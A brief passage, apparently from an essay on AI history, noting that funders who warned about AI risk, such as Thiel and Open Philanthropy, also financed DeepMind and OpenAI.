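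The two explanations also overlap, because the network that warned about AI had helped to build it. Thiel was funding the Singularity Institute when he invested in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI its $30 million five years before ChatGPT.
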